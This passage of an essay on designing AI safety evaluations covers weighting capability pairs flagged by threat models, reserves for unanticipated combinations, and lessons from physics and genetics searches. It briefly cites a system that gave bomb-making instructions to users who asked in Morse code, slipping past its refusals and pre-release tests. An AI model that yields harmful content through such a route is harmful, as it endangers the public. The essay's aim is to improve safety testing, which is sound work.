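When interactions between capabilities are large, giving zero weight to pairs that the threat model didn't flag means missing dangerous combinations that the evaluator would almost certainly have found by testing them. Zero weights make more sense when the tests are so weak that they would have had little chance of detecting those combinations anyway.

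The comparison also assumes that the evaluator runs all 466 arms regardless of the weights. An evaluator who ignored the unflagged pairs could skip their 415 arms and move those runs to the other 51, giving them about 3,400 runs each instead of 370. The power for a flagged pair would then be almost 100%, and the 81% break-even point would fall to about 61%. This strengthens the case for testing only the flagged pairs, but the threat models would still have to flag more than half of the real interactions, and the evaluator would have no data on the rest.

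### Safeguards with the same blind spots

So far, missing an unanticipated interaction has counted the same as missing a flagged one. There is an argument that it should count for more:

1. Evaluators use threat models to decide which pairs to test most thoroughly.
2. Developers use the same threat models to decide which safeguards to build.
3. A pair that no threat model names is therefore likely to face both weaker tests and weaker safeguards.
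4. The expected harm from an undetected interaction depends on how likely the interaction is and on how likely the safeguards are to fail.
5. Weights based only on the probability of an interaction therefore give unanticipated pairs too little.

There is some direct evidence that developers build safeguards this way. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, Anthropic planned protections against novel chemical and biological weapons that would cover "the most likely vectors for this threat".

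More AI systems now combine safety training with filters on inputs and outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time both fail in 1% of cases, but even a modest correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises this to 3.7%.

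Dung and Mai's theoretical analysis of seven alignment techniques found notable differences between the techniques as well as shared weaknesses. Experiments with software have measured shared failures more directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

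The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release. The ability to read Morse code is harmless by itself, but combined with knowledge of explosives, it got past the system's refusals and the tests before release.

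The effect on the weights could be large. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of the harm from flagged pairs but only 30% from unanticipated ones. A flagged pair with a 5% chance of interacting then has a 0.5% chance of an interaction that gets past the safeguards, and an unanticipated pair with a 0.5% chance of interacting has a 0.35% chance. The ratio between them falls from 10 to about 1.4. In this example, missing an unanticipated interaction does seven times as much harm as missing a flagged one, and the 10-to-1 weights beat equal weights only if q exceeds about 55%, instead of 15%. If q is a third, equal weights are better once missing an unanticipated interaction does about three times as much harm.

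The claim that unanticipated pairs face much weaker safeguards is the most doubtful step, because some safeguards don't depend on anyone having foreseen the route to harm. A system without permission to send money can't be tricked into sending it, whichever capabilities it combines. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic also planned to log all critical activities in its AI development and have AI search the logs for problems. The 90% and 30% above are invented, and the gap would be much smaller for a developer that relies mostly on general safeguards.

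One broader reply to the argument is that threat models carry real information. If the experts are right, a flagged pair is ten times as likely to interact as an unflagged one, and ignoring this would waste knowledge that took years to build. The argument is consistent with this, because it supports lowering the weight of flagged pairs, not always weighting them the same as unflagged ones.

Developers can also revise their threat models. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May to match the relevant threat model better, and Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with a process for adding entirely new kinds of risk. But somebody has to notice a danger before adding it to a threat model, and if evaluators test only flagged combinations, that may not happen until after release. Revision therefore works better when evaluators also test some combinations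 that nobody has flagged.

The last reply is that open search uses up scarce runs. With 370 runs per arm, testing the 20 flagged pairs takes about 19,000 runs and should produce 0.7 true discoveries on average, or one per 27,000 runs. Testing the other 415 pairs takes another 154,000 runs for about one true discovery. An unanticipated interaction takes about six times as many runs to find as an anticipated one. This is a strong reason not to divide the runs equally among all pairs, unless missing an unanticipated interaction is about six times as bad as missing an anticipated one. A compromise is to keep a *reserve*, part of the error budget and of the runs, for unanticipated combinations.

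### Ways to keep a reserve

The table compares four kinds of reserve. The extra runs are in addition to those for the flagged pairs and their single-capability arms, and each arm or configuration again gets 370 runs.

| Reserve | Extra runs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight for all 415 unflagged pairs | 154,000 | An interaction in any pair on the list |
| Separate error budget for 20 later proposals | 30,000 | Interactions in the proposed pairs, including pairs with new capabilities |
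| Covering array with eight configurations | 3,000 | Harm in some configuration, but not which pair caused it |
| Random sample of 60 unflagged pairs | 22,000 | Roughly how common interactions are among unflagged pairs |

An evaluator who wants to concentrate on the 20 flagged pairs can still give every pair a minimum weight by first spreading part of the error budget evenly over all 435. The next table shows how this affects the power to detect an interaction of 3.7 standard errors.

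| Budget spread evenly | Power if flagged | Power if unflagged | Average if q is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0% | 27% |
| 5% | 81% | 24% | 43% |
| 20% | 79% | 35% | 50% |
| 71% (the 10-to-1 weights) | 70% | 47% | 54% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Spreading 5% of the budget gives every unflagged pair a 24% chance of discovery and lowers each flagged pair's chance by about half a percentage point. Roeder and Wasserman suggest spreading 1% or 5% in a similar way when researchers estimate weights from grouped data. An evaluator who has already run the arms, which is the expensive part, therefore has little reason to give any pair zero weight.

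For a fixed list of pairs, setting aside a separate part of a Bonferroni error budget is the same as giving those pairs a minimum weight, but a separate budget can also cover pairs that aren't on the list yet. Suppose the evaluator keeps 0.01 of the total 0.05 for up to 20 later proposals, with a threshold of 0.0005 each. Testing a proposed pair on new runs then has about 65% power. Power in the original search falls slightly, from 70% to 68% for flagged pairs and from 47% to 44% for the others. This is the only one of the four reserves that can include a capability missing from the original list, but a person, or a search agent like the one in DISCO, has to propose the right pair.

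**A covering array.** Software engineers often test many settings together instead of one pair at a time. A *covering array* for pairs is a set of configurations in which every two capabilities appear in all four states: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. For 30 capabilities, eight configurations are enough:

1. In the first configuration, switch every capability off.
2. Give each capability a different set of four of the other seven configurations. There are 35 such sets, so 30 capabilities fit.
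3. Switch each capability on only in its own four configurations.

Any two sets of four out of seven must overlap, so every pair of capabilities is on together at least once. The sets are also different, so each capability in a pair is on at least once without the other. Both are off in the first configuration.

A covering array needs only eight configurations instead of 466 arms, but it doesn't measure interactions. Each configuration after the first has about 17 capabilities switched on, which form about 136 pairs, so if one configuration produces harm, finding the cause takes further tests. Another capability might also suppress harm that a pair would otherwise cause, as one of the scaffolds did in *ClawsBench*. And the system might not use both capabilities in a pair, especially if the tasks give it no reason to.

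The method works best for harms that almost never occur without the dangerous pair. In the study by Xie and colleagues, 34% of runs with both skills were harmful on average, compared with at most 1.4% in the other arms. An interaction that large would almost certainly appear in 100 runs per configuration, or 800 in total, provided the tasks prompted it and nothing suppressed it.

**Random sampling.** The evaluator can also test a random sample of unflagged pairs to estimate how many dangerous ones the threat models have missed. Suppose the evaluator tests 60 of the 415 and finds none. By the *rule of three*, which divides three by the number of trials, the 95% upper limit on the dangerous share is 3/60, or 5%. That is some 20 of the 415 pairs. (An exact calculation for a list of this length gives 18.)

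This limit assumes that each test always detects a real interaction. If the power is 70%, the limit rises to about 7%, or 29 pairs. With 200 runs per arm, the test of an unflagged pair has only 15% power, and the limit rises to about a third of the list. Testing a few pairs with high power is therefore more useful than testing many with low power.

Even finding no interactions in a sample of 60 pairs wouldn't confirm the experts' estimate of 0.5%, because the upper limit would be 5%, and unflagged pairs could still be as dangerous as flagged ones. The sample is also a poor way to find rare interactions. If two of the 415 unflagged pairs are dangerous, it has only a 27% chance of including either. But it could show that the threat models are bad. If three of the 60 pairs interacted, the evaluator should expect about 21 interactions among all 415. With only one real interaction among the flagged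 pairs, q would be about 5%, well below the 15% needed for the 10-to-1 weights to help. The evaluator could then change the weights for the next model.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Some critics might object that the false discovery rate is the wrong thing to control in safety testing, because a false alarm requires some extra runs and perhaps delays a release, while a missed interaction could lead to deaths. Kaur's rule for such decisions is that if releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to L.

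The same reasoning can determine which pairs deserve a closer look. Suppose missing an interaction is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. An unflagged pair with a 0.5% chance of interacting has odds of 1 to 199, so it deserves a closer look if the evidence at least doubles those odds. For a 10-point interaction and 200 runs per arm, a p-value of about 0.05 is enough. That threshold is roughly 650 times as lenient as the one under the 10-to-1 weights. A flagged pair with a 5% chance of interacting deserves a closer look unless its p-value is above about 0.23.

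The objection is right about the first look at the data, but an evaluator can use a lenient threshold to choose pairs for further testing and control false discoveries only in the confirmation stage. The two-stage design with registered hypotheses already did this. It raised the statistical power for an unflagged pair from 15% to 60% with no more runs than a single-stage search.

In that design, with 100 runs per arm and a first threshold of 0.05, about 39% of real 10-point interactions never reach the confirmation stage. Loosening the threshold further, to 0.20, would reduce this to 14% but send about 84 unflagged pairs forward instead of 22. With the same total of 93,200 runs, the confirmation stage would then have too few runs per pair, and overall power would fall to about 50%. Increasing the total to about 138,000 runs would raise power to about 82%. An evaluator who considers misses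 very serious therefore needs to add confirmation runs as well as loosen the first threshold.

Roeder and Wasserman describe earlier research on two-stage genetic studies, which found that analysing both stages together gives more statistical power than treating the second as a separate replication. An AI evaluator could also analyse both stages together, but would have to plan the joint analysis in advance and set a threshold that accounts for the selection in the first stage.

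Testing in two stages also takes time, and a release decision may not be able to wait. The developer could then treat every pair flagged in the first stage as dangerous for the time being and withhold one of the two capabilities until the confirmation runs are finished. Withholding a capability is easy if it is a separate tool, but much harder if it is built into the model.

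## Evidence from physics and genetics on targeted and open searches

AI evaluators don't yet have a record of how often threat models point to the right combinations, but some older sciences have similar records of their own searches. Physicists and geneticists have looked for the same things with targeted searches, which follow a theory or earlier findings, and with open searches, which look for anything unusual.

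### The first gravitational wave

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that Einstein predicted in 1916. The two LIGO observatories in the United States detect them by measuring tiny changes in the length of their arms. On September 14, 2015, they made the first detection, GW150914, which came from two merging black holes about 36 and 29 times as heavy as the Sun.

Four programs were searching the data live. Two were open searches for any short burst that reached both detectors at nearly the same time. The other two compared the data with a *template bank*, a library of waveforms calculated from general relativity. According to *Localization and Broadband Follow-up of the Gravitational-Wave Transient GW150914* (2016), both template programs looked only for mergers that involve a neutron star, and neither reported anything. One open program, described in *coherent WaveBurst, a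 pipeline for unmodeled gravitational-wave data analysis* (Drago, Gayathri and colleagues, 2020), reported the signal within three minutes, and the other found it independently within hours.

The physicists later searched the same data with a wider template bank. *GW150914* (2016) reports that the bank covered objects of 1 to 99 solar masses and that the signal was the strongest event in the period. To estimate how often noise alone would produce an event this strong, the physicists shifted one detector's data in time so that no real wave could line up in both. For the open search, many such shifts turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years in which any match between the detectors was due to chance.

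The table combines results from *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) and the discovery paper, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott and colleagues, 2016).

| Search | Assumption about the signal | Rate of equally strong false alarms | Chance of one in 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No particular change in pitch | 1 in 8,400 years | 5 in a million |
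| Open | Pitch rises over time | below 1 in 22,500 years | below 2 in a million |
| Template bank | Merger that follows general relativity | below 1 in 203,000 years | below 2 in ten million |

The second row corresponds to 4.6 standard errors and the third to more than 5.1. Both are limits, because no coincidence in the background data was as strong as the signal. The template search therefore gave stronger evidence, but the table can't show how much stronger. *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (Panther, Moncrieff and Button, 2026) reports a false-alarm probability of about 1.4 in a hundred billion from a second template analysis.

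Even the mild assumption in the second row helped. Without it, four coincidences in the background data were stronger than the signal, all caused by brief glitches that happened to line up. Sorting events by how their pitch changes put those four in a different class from the signal. Because there were three classes, the physicists multiplied the false alarm rate by three, a Bonferroni correction.

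The evidence for the first alert was much weaker. Little background data was available, so the live program could only put the rate of such false alarms below about one in 2.7 years. That was enough for an alert, because the threshold was one false alarm a month. The alert was a lenient first stage, followed later by a stricter analysis.

### Why the live template searches missed it

Published accounts differ on why the template programs reported nothing. Cannon, Caudill and colleagues (2020), who develop one of the two programs, write in *GstLAL* that it could have detected black hole mergers but was not allowed to search for them. The LIGO collaboration wanted to analyse those mergers blind, and saw no need for quick results because two black holes shouldn't give off light for telescopes to detect. Panther and colleagues instead point out that template programs need more than a week of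 stable operation to estimate significance reliably, and the detectors had been running for two days.

The first explanation fits the evidence better. *Upper limits on the rates of binary neutron star and neutron-star–black-hole mergers* (2016) gives the limits of both live template banks. GstLAL's bank covered a heavier object of up to 16 solar masses and a lighter one of up to 2.8, and the other program's bank covered two objects of up to 12 each. A merger of 36 and 29 solar masses was far outside both ranges, so running the programs longer would not have helped. The collaborations also treated the lack of a detection as evidence against a neutron-star merger, which makes sense only if the programs were working. The shortage of data may also have been an obstacle, and it helps explain why the final significance took longer to establish.

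The collaboration had left black hole mergers to a slower analysis because it judged them less urgent, not because it thought them implausible. Without the open search, that analysis would very probably have found GW150914 some weeks later. An AI evaluator who gives a pair of capabilities no weight in a quick pre-release test could similarly plan to test it afterwards, but the system may already be in use by then.

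The open search also had a drawback. The first notice to astronomers didn't mention the masses, although coherent WaveBurst had estimated them within minutes. Twenty-five teams responded, and some searched nearby galaxies in case neutron stars or a collapsing star had caused the signal. Most would not have favoured those galaxies if they had known the signal came from black holes, which LIGO can detect much farther away. They learned its source about three weeks after the event.

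### A weaker signal and the opposite result

On December 23, 2015, the GstLAL team widened its live template bank to include black holes. Three days later, a signal arrived from another black hole merger, with a peak about a third as strong as that of the first, GW150914. *GW151226* (2016) reports that a live template search identified the new signal within 70 seconds, while the open searches that had found GW150914 missed it. The new signal was weaker than the detector noise at every moment, and the program could detect it only by adding up its match with a template over the whole signal.

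Within four months, therefore, each approach missed a real event that the other found. Panther and colleagues describe open searches as generally less sensitive, but better at finding signals that the template banks represent poorly, such as mergers on elongated orbits. In 2019 the open search coherent WaveBurst played a significant part in detecting GW190521, the heaviest merger observed at the time.

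Looser rules have also brought discoveries and false alarms. Cannon and colleagues describe how their program began to report candidates that appeared in only one detector. The change helped it find two neutron-star mergers that other live programs missed, but the team later had to retract several public alerts that noise had caused.

AI evaluators can expect the same division between open and targeted searches. A fairly crude open search can detect an interaction as large as the 32-point average in the study by Xie and colleagues, while a 10-point interaction probably needs a targeted test with many runs. AI testing differs more from physics in what each extra search requires. Once LIGO has recorded its data, another search needs only people and computing time, but each additional pair of capabilities needs its own experimental arm. The nearest equivalent to reusing LIGO's data is to search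 existing transcripts for harms that nobody specified in advance.

AI evaluators can confirm a finding more easily than physicists can. Each black hole merger happens only once, so physicists had to rely on a second detector and on search methods that respond to different noise. An evaluator can repeat the runs, provided the developer keeps that version of the model available. However, although black holes will merge in the same way next year, the next model may not combine its capabilities as this one does.

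### The ATLAS general search

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider usually look for particular new particles that a theory predicts. In *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2019) instead searched collisions that its detector recorded in 2015 for any departure from the *Standard Model*, the established theory of particles and forces.

The search sorted collisions into 704 classes by the particles they produced, such as two muons, a photon and four jets (sprays of particles). It kept the 686 classes with enough expected events for a statistical analysis. In each class, a program compared the data with simulations of the Standard Model on two measures of the total mass and energy. It scanned every continuous range of values and picked the one with the largest excess or shortfall. The program scanned 518,320 such ranges in all, which the paper calls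 regions.

Many of these regions overlap, so an ordinary Bonferroni correction would have been far too strict. The collaboration instead simulated the entire search thousands of times, assuming no new physics. For one of the two measures, about 15% of the simulated searches had at least one class with a p-value below 0.0001, and 2% had at least three. The collaboration would follow up on a deviation in the real data if fewer than 5% of the simulated searches produced one as large. Two or three moderate deviations together could also justify a follow-up.

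The follow-up turns the deviation into a single hypothesis:

1. Analyse the same data again with a better estimate of the expected number of events.
2. If the deviation remains, fix the class and the region where it appeared.
3. Test only that region in a new dataset of similar or larger size.

As in the two-stage designs for capability pairs, the first stage can be lenient because the final test uses new data. With two measures and three ways to trigger a follow-up on each, the chance of at least one needless follow-up could be as high as 30%, but a needless follow-up would create some extra work for the collaboration rather than a false discovery.

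None was necessary, because the smallest p-value in any class was about 0.0027, and more than half of the simulated searches produced one at least that small by chance. A dedicated search of the same data had found an excess of photon pairs at a mass of about 750 GeV, which amounted to 3.9 standard errors before any correction for the number of places searched. The excess was less significant in the general search, which selected events differently, and it did not reappear in the 2016 data. New data are therefore just as important for a targeted search that covers many possibilities as for a general one.

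### How sensitive the general search was

To see what the search could have found, the collaboration deleted a known process from its simulations and checked whether the program would flag the difference. About 80% of simulated searches triggered a follow-up when it removed the joint production of W and Z particles, and about 70% did when it removed a rarer process, which produces top quarks and a photon. The real data triggered a follow-up in both cases, so the program would have led physicists to both processes even if nobody had known about them.

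The collaboration also added hypothetical particles to the simulations. With about 10 inverse femtobarns of data (a measure of the number of collisions), the two-stage search could discover gluinos, the predicted partners of the particles that bind quarks, up to a mass of about 1.1 TeV. A dedicated search was expected to reach 1.35 TeV with the same amount of data. The comparison is rough because the two studies made different assumptions about how gluinos decay. Collisions also produce heavier gluinos much less often, so the gap in sensitivity is wider than the gap in mass.

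The general search also had blind spots. The collaboration excluded eight classes with an electron and one or more jets, because jets that the detector mistakes for electrons are hard to simulate. The program set aside about 41% of the regions because the predictions there were too uncertain, although physicists separately checked those with more than three events. A new particle whose effects were spread thinly over many classes might not have stood out in any of them.

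Two later open searches also found no significant deviation. In 2021 the CMS Collaboration, which runs another detector at the same collider, published *MUSiC*, a search of several hundred classes with roughly eleven times as much data. In 2024 ATLAS published a search in which a neural network learned what ordinary collisions look like and picked out the unusual ones. These results are weak evidence against open searches in particular, since the dedicated searches at the collider haven't established any particle beyond the Standard Model either.

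AI evaluators could easily copy the deletion test. They could take a pair of capabilities known to interact, hide it from the people who write the threat models and propose combinations, and see whether the open part of the evaluation finds it. One pair wouldn't be enough to draw conclusions from, but repeating the test with a dozen would give a rough estimate of how often the open part misses such pairs.

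The scale of the ATLAS search would be harder to copy. Searching a new class of collisions requires only more analysis, because the detector has already recorded the events. Testing every pair and triple of 30 capabilities would take 4,526 arms, or about 905,000 runs at 200 per arm. Physicists also have a theory that predicts how many events to expect in each class. AI evaluators have no such theory, so they have to measure their baseline in other arms and choose between additive and either-route baselines. However, they can start confirmation runs the same day, while physicists have to wait for the collider's next year of operation.

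### Candidate genes for depression

Before geneticists could cheaply test the whole genome, they picked *candidate genes* whose known biology seemed relevant to a disease. For depression, a popular candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported, from a study of 847 people in New Zealand, that stressful events led to depression more often in people with a short version of this gene. This claimed interaction between a gene and stress, which resembles an interaction between two AI capabilities, prompted many further studies.

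Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, tested 18 candidate genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They preregistered their analyses, used several definitions of depression, and tested interactions with experiences such as childhood abuse and poverty. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants in these genes affected depression, either alone or in combination with a person's circumstances. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Border and colleagues also showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain these results, and concluded that the many earlier positive findings were probably false.

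Weak evidence and lenient thresholds can produce a literature of mostly false positives. Suppose that 1% of candidate hypotheses are true, each study has 10% power, and researchers accept p-values of 0.05 or lower. Then about 98% of positive results will be false. More small studies don't fix this if researchers can try several definitions of depression and journals prefer positive results.

Genome-wide scans did much better. They test millions of variants without regard to biology, and they usually require a p-value below 0.00000005, the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of depression identifies 102 independent variants* (Howard, Adams and colleagues, 2019) combined data on 807,553 people. When the 102 variants were checked in another 1.3 million people, 87 were significant again after correction. Each variant changes the odds of depression by only a few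 percent, so a study of 847 people had almost no chance of detecting one. But these scans looked for the effects of single variants, so their success doesn't show that an open search for interactions would work as well.

The candidate genes geneticists picked were no better than genes chosen at random. But their mistake was testing only those genes, with lenient thresholds and small samples. If they had scanned about 20,000 genes and given the 18 candidates ten times the weight of the rest, the significance thresholds for the other genes would have fallen by less than 1%, so the poor guesses would have done little harm.

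Threat models could fail in the same way, since they also rest largely on plausible stories about mechanisms. They may be more reliable, because an evaluator can often see how an attack would use each capability, while much of the biology linking a gene to mood is unknown. AI interactions can also be far stronger than the effect of a genetic variant, so false claims about them should be easier to expose. But a plausible mechanism and many small positive studies were not enough to establish a genetic effect on depression, and an evaluator shouldn't treat them as enough to establish an interaction between two capabilities.

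### When prior knowledge helped a genome scan

Prior knowledge has worked better in genetics when it came from measured results. In a simulation by Roeder and Wasserman, using linkage data raised the number of discoveries from two to five. Weights and similar methods have also helped with real genomes.

Sveinbjornsson, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2016), in *Weighting sequence variants based on their annotation increases power of whole-genome association studies*, used the genomes of 2,636 Icelanders and association results for 219 traits to estimate how often different kinds of variants were associated with a trait. Variants that disable a gene had associations far more often than variants outside genes. The team used these rates as weights in a Bonferroni correction and found more power than with equal weights. Later studies by deCODE Genetics, the company behind the work, set significance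 thresholds about 330 times as lenient for gene-disabling variants as for the least promising variants, which still had a weight above zero.

A second example comes from research on the genetics of very long-lived people. Such people are rare, so ordinary genome scans have little power. Fortney, Dobriban and colleagues (2015), in *Genome-Wide Scan Informed by Age-Related Disease Identifies Loci for Exceptional Human Longevity*, used 14 large studies of diseases and other traits to decide where in the genome to look harder. With a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, an ordinary scan found one location and the informed scan found eight. Four of the eight, including the one the ordinary scan had found, were confirmed in other groups of people, and a fifth had suggestive support. Some of the other three may be false, or the follow-up groups may have been too small to confirm them.

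In both cases, researchers learned from large datasets which guesses tended to be right. AI evaluators could build a similar record by counting how many interactions on earlier models involved flagged pairs, but it would grow slowly. At three interactions per model, nine models would give 27. If nine of those involved flagged pairs, the 95% interval for the true share would run from roughly a sixth to a half. The lower end is barely above the 15% needed for the 10-to-1 weights to help with interactions of 3.7 standard errors. The count would also overstate the share involving flagged pairs unless the evaluator corrected for the greater power of the tests on those pairs.

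The record could also go out of date. The genetics of longevity will be much the same in ten years, but interactions between capabilities can differ greatly from one model to the next. Weights learned from earlier models would therefore need checking on each new model, using pairs that the evaluator picks at random. Geneticists can also test millions of variants with one blood sample, so their open scans cost little more than targeted ones, whereas an evaluator has to pay to test each pair.
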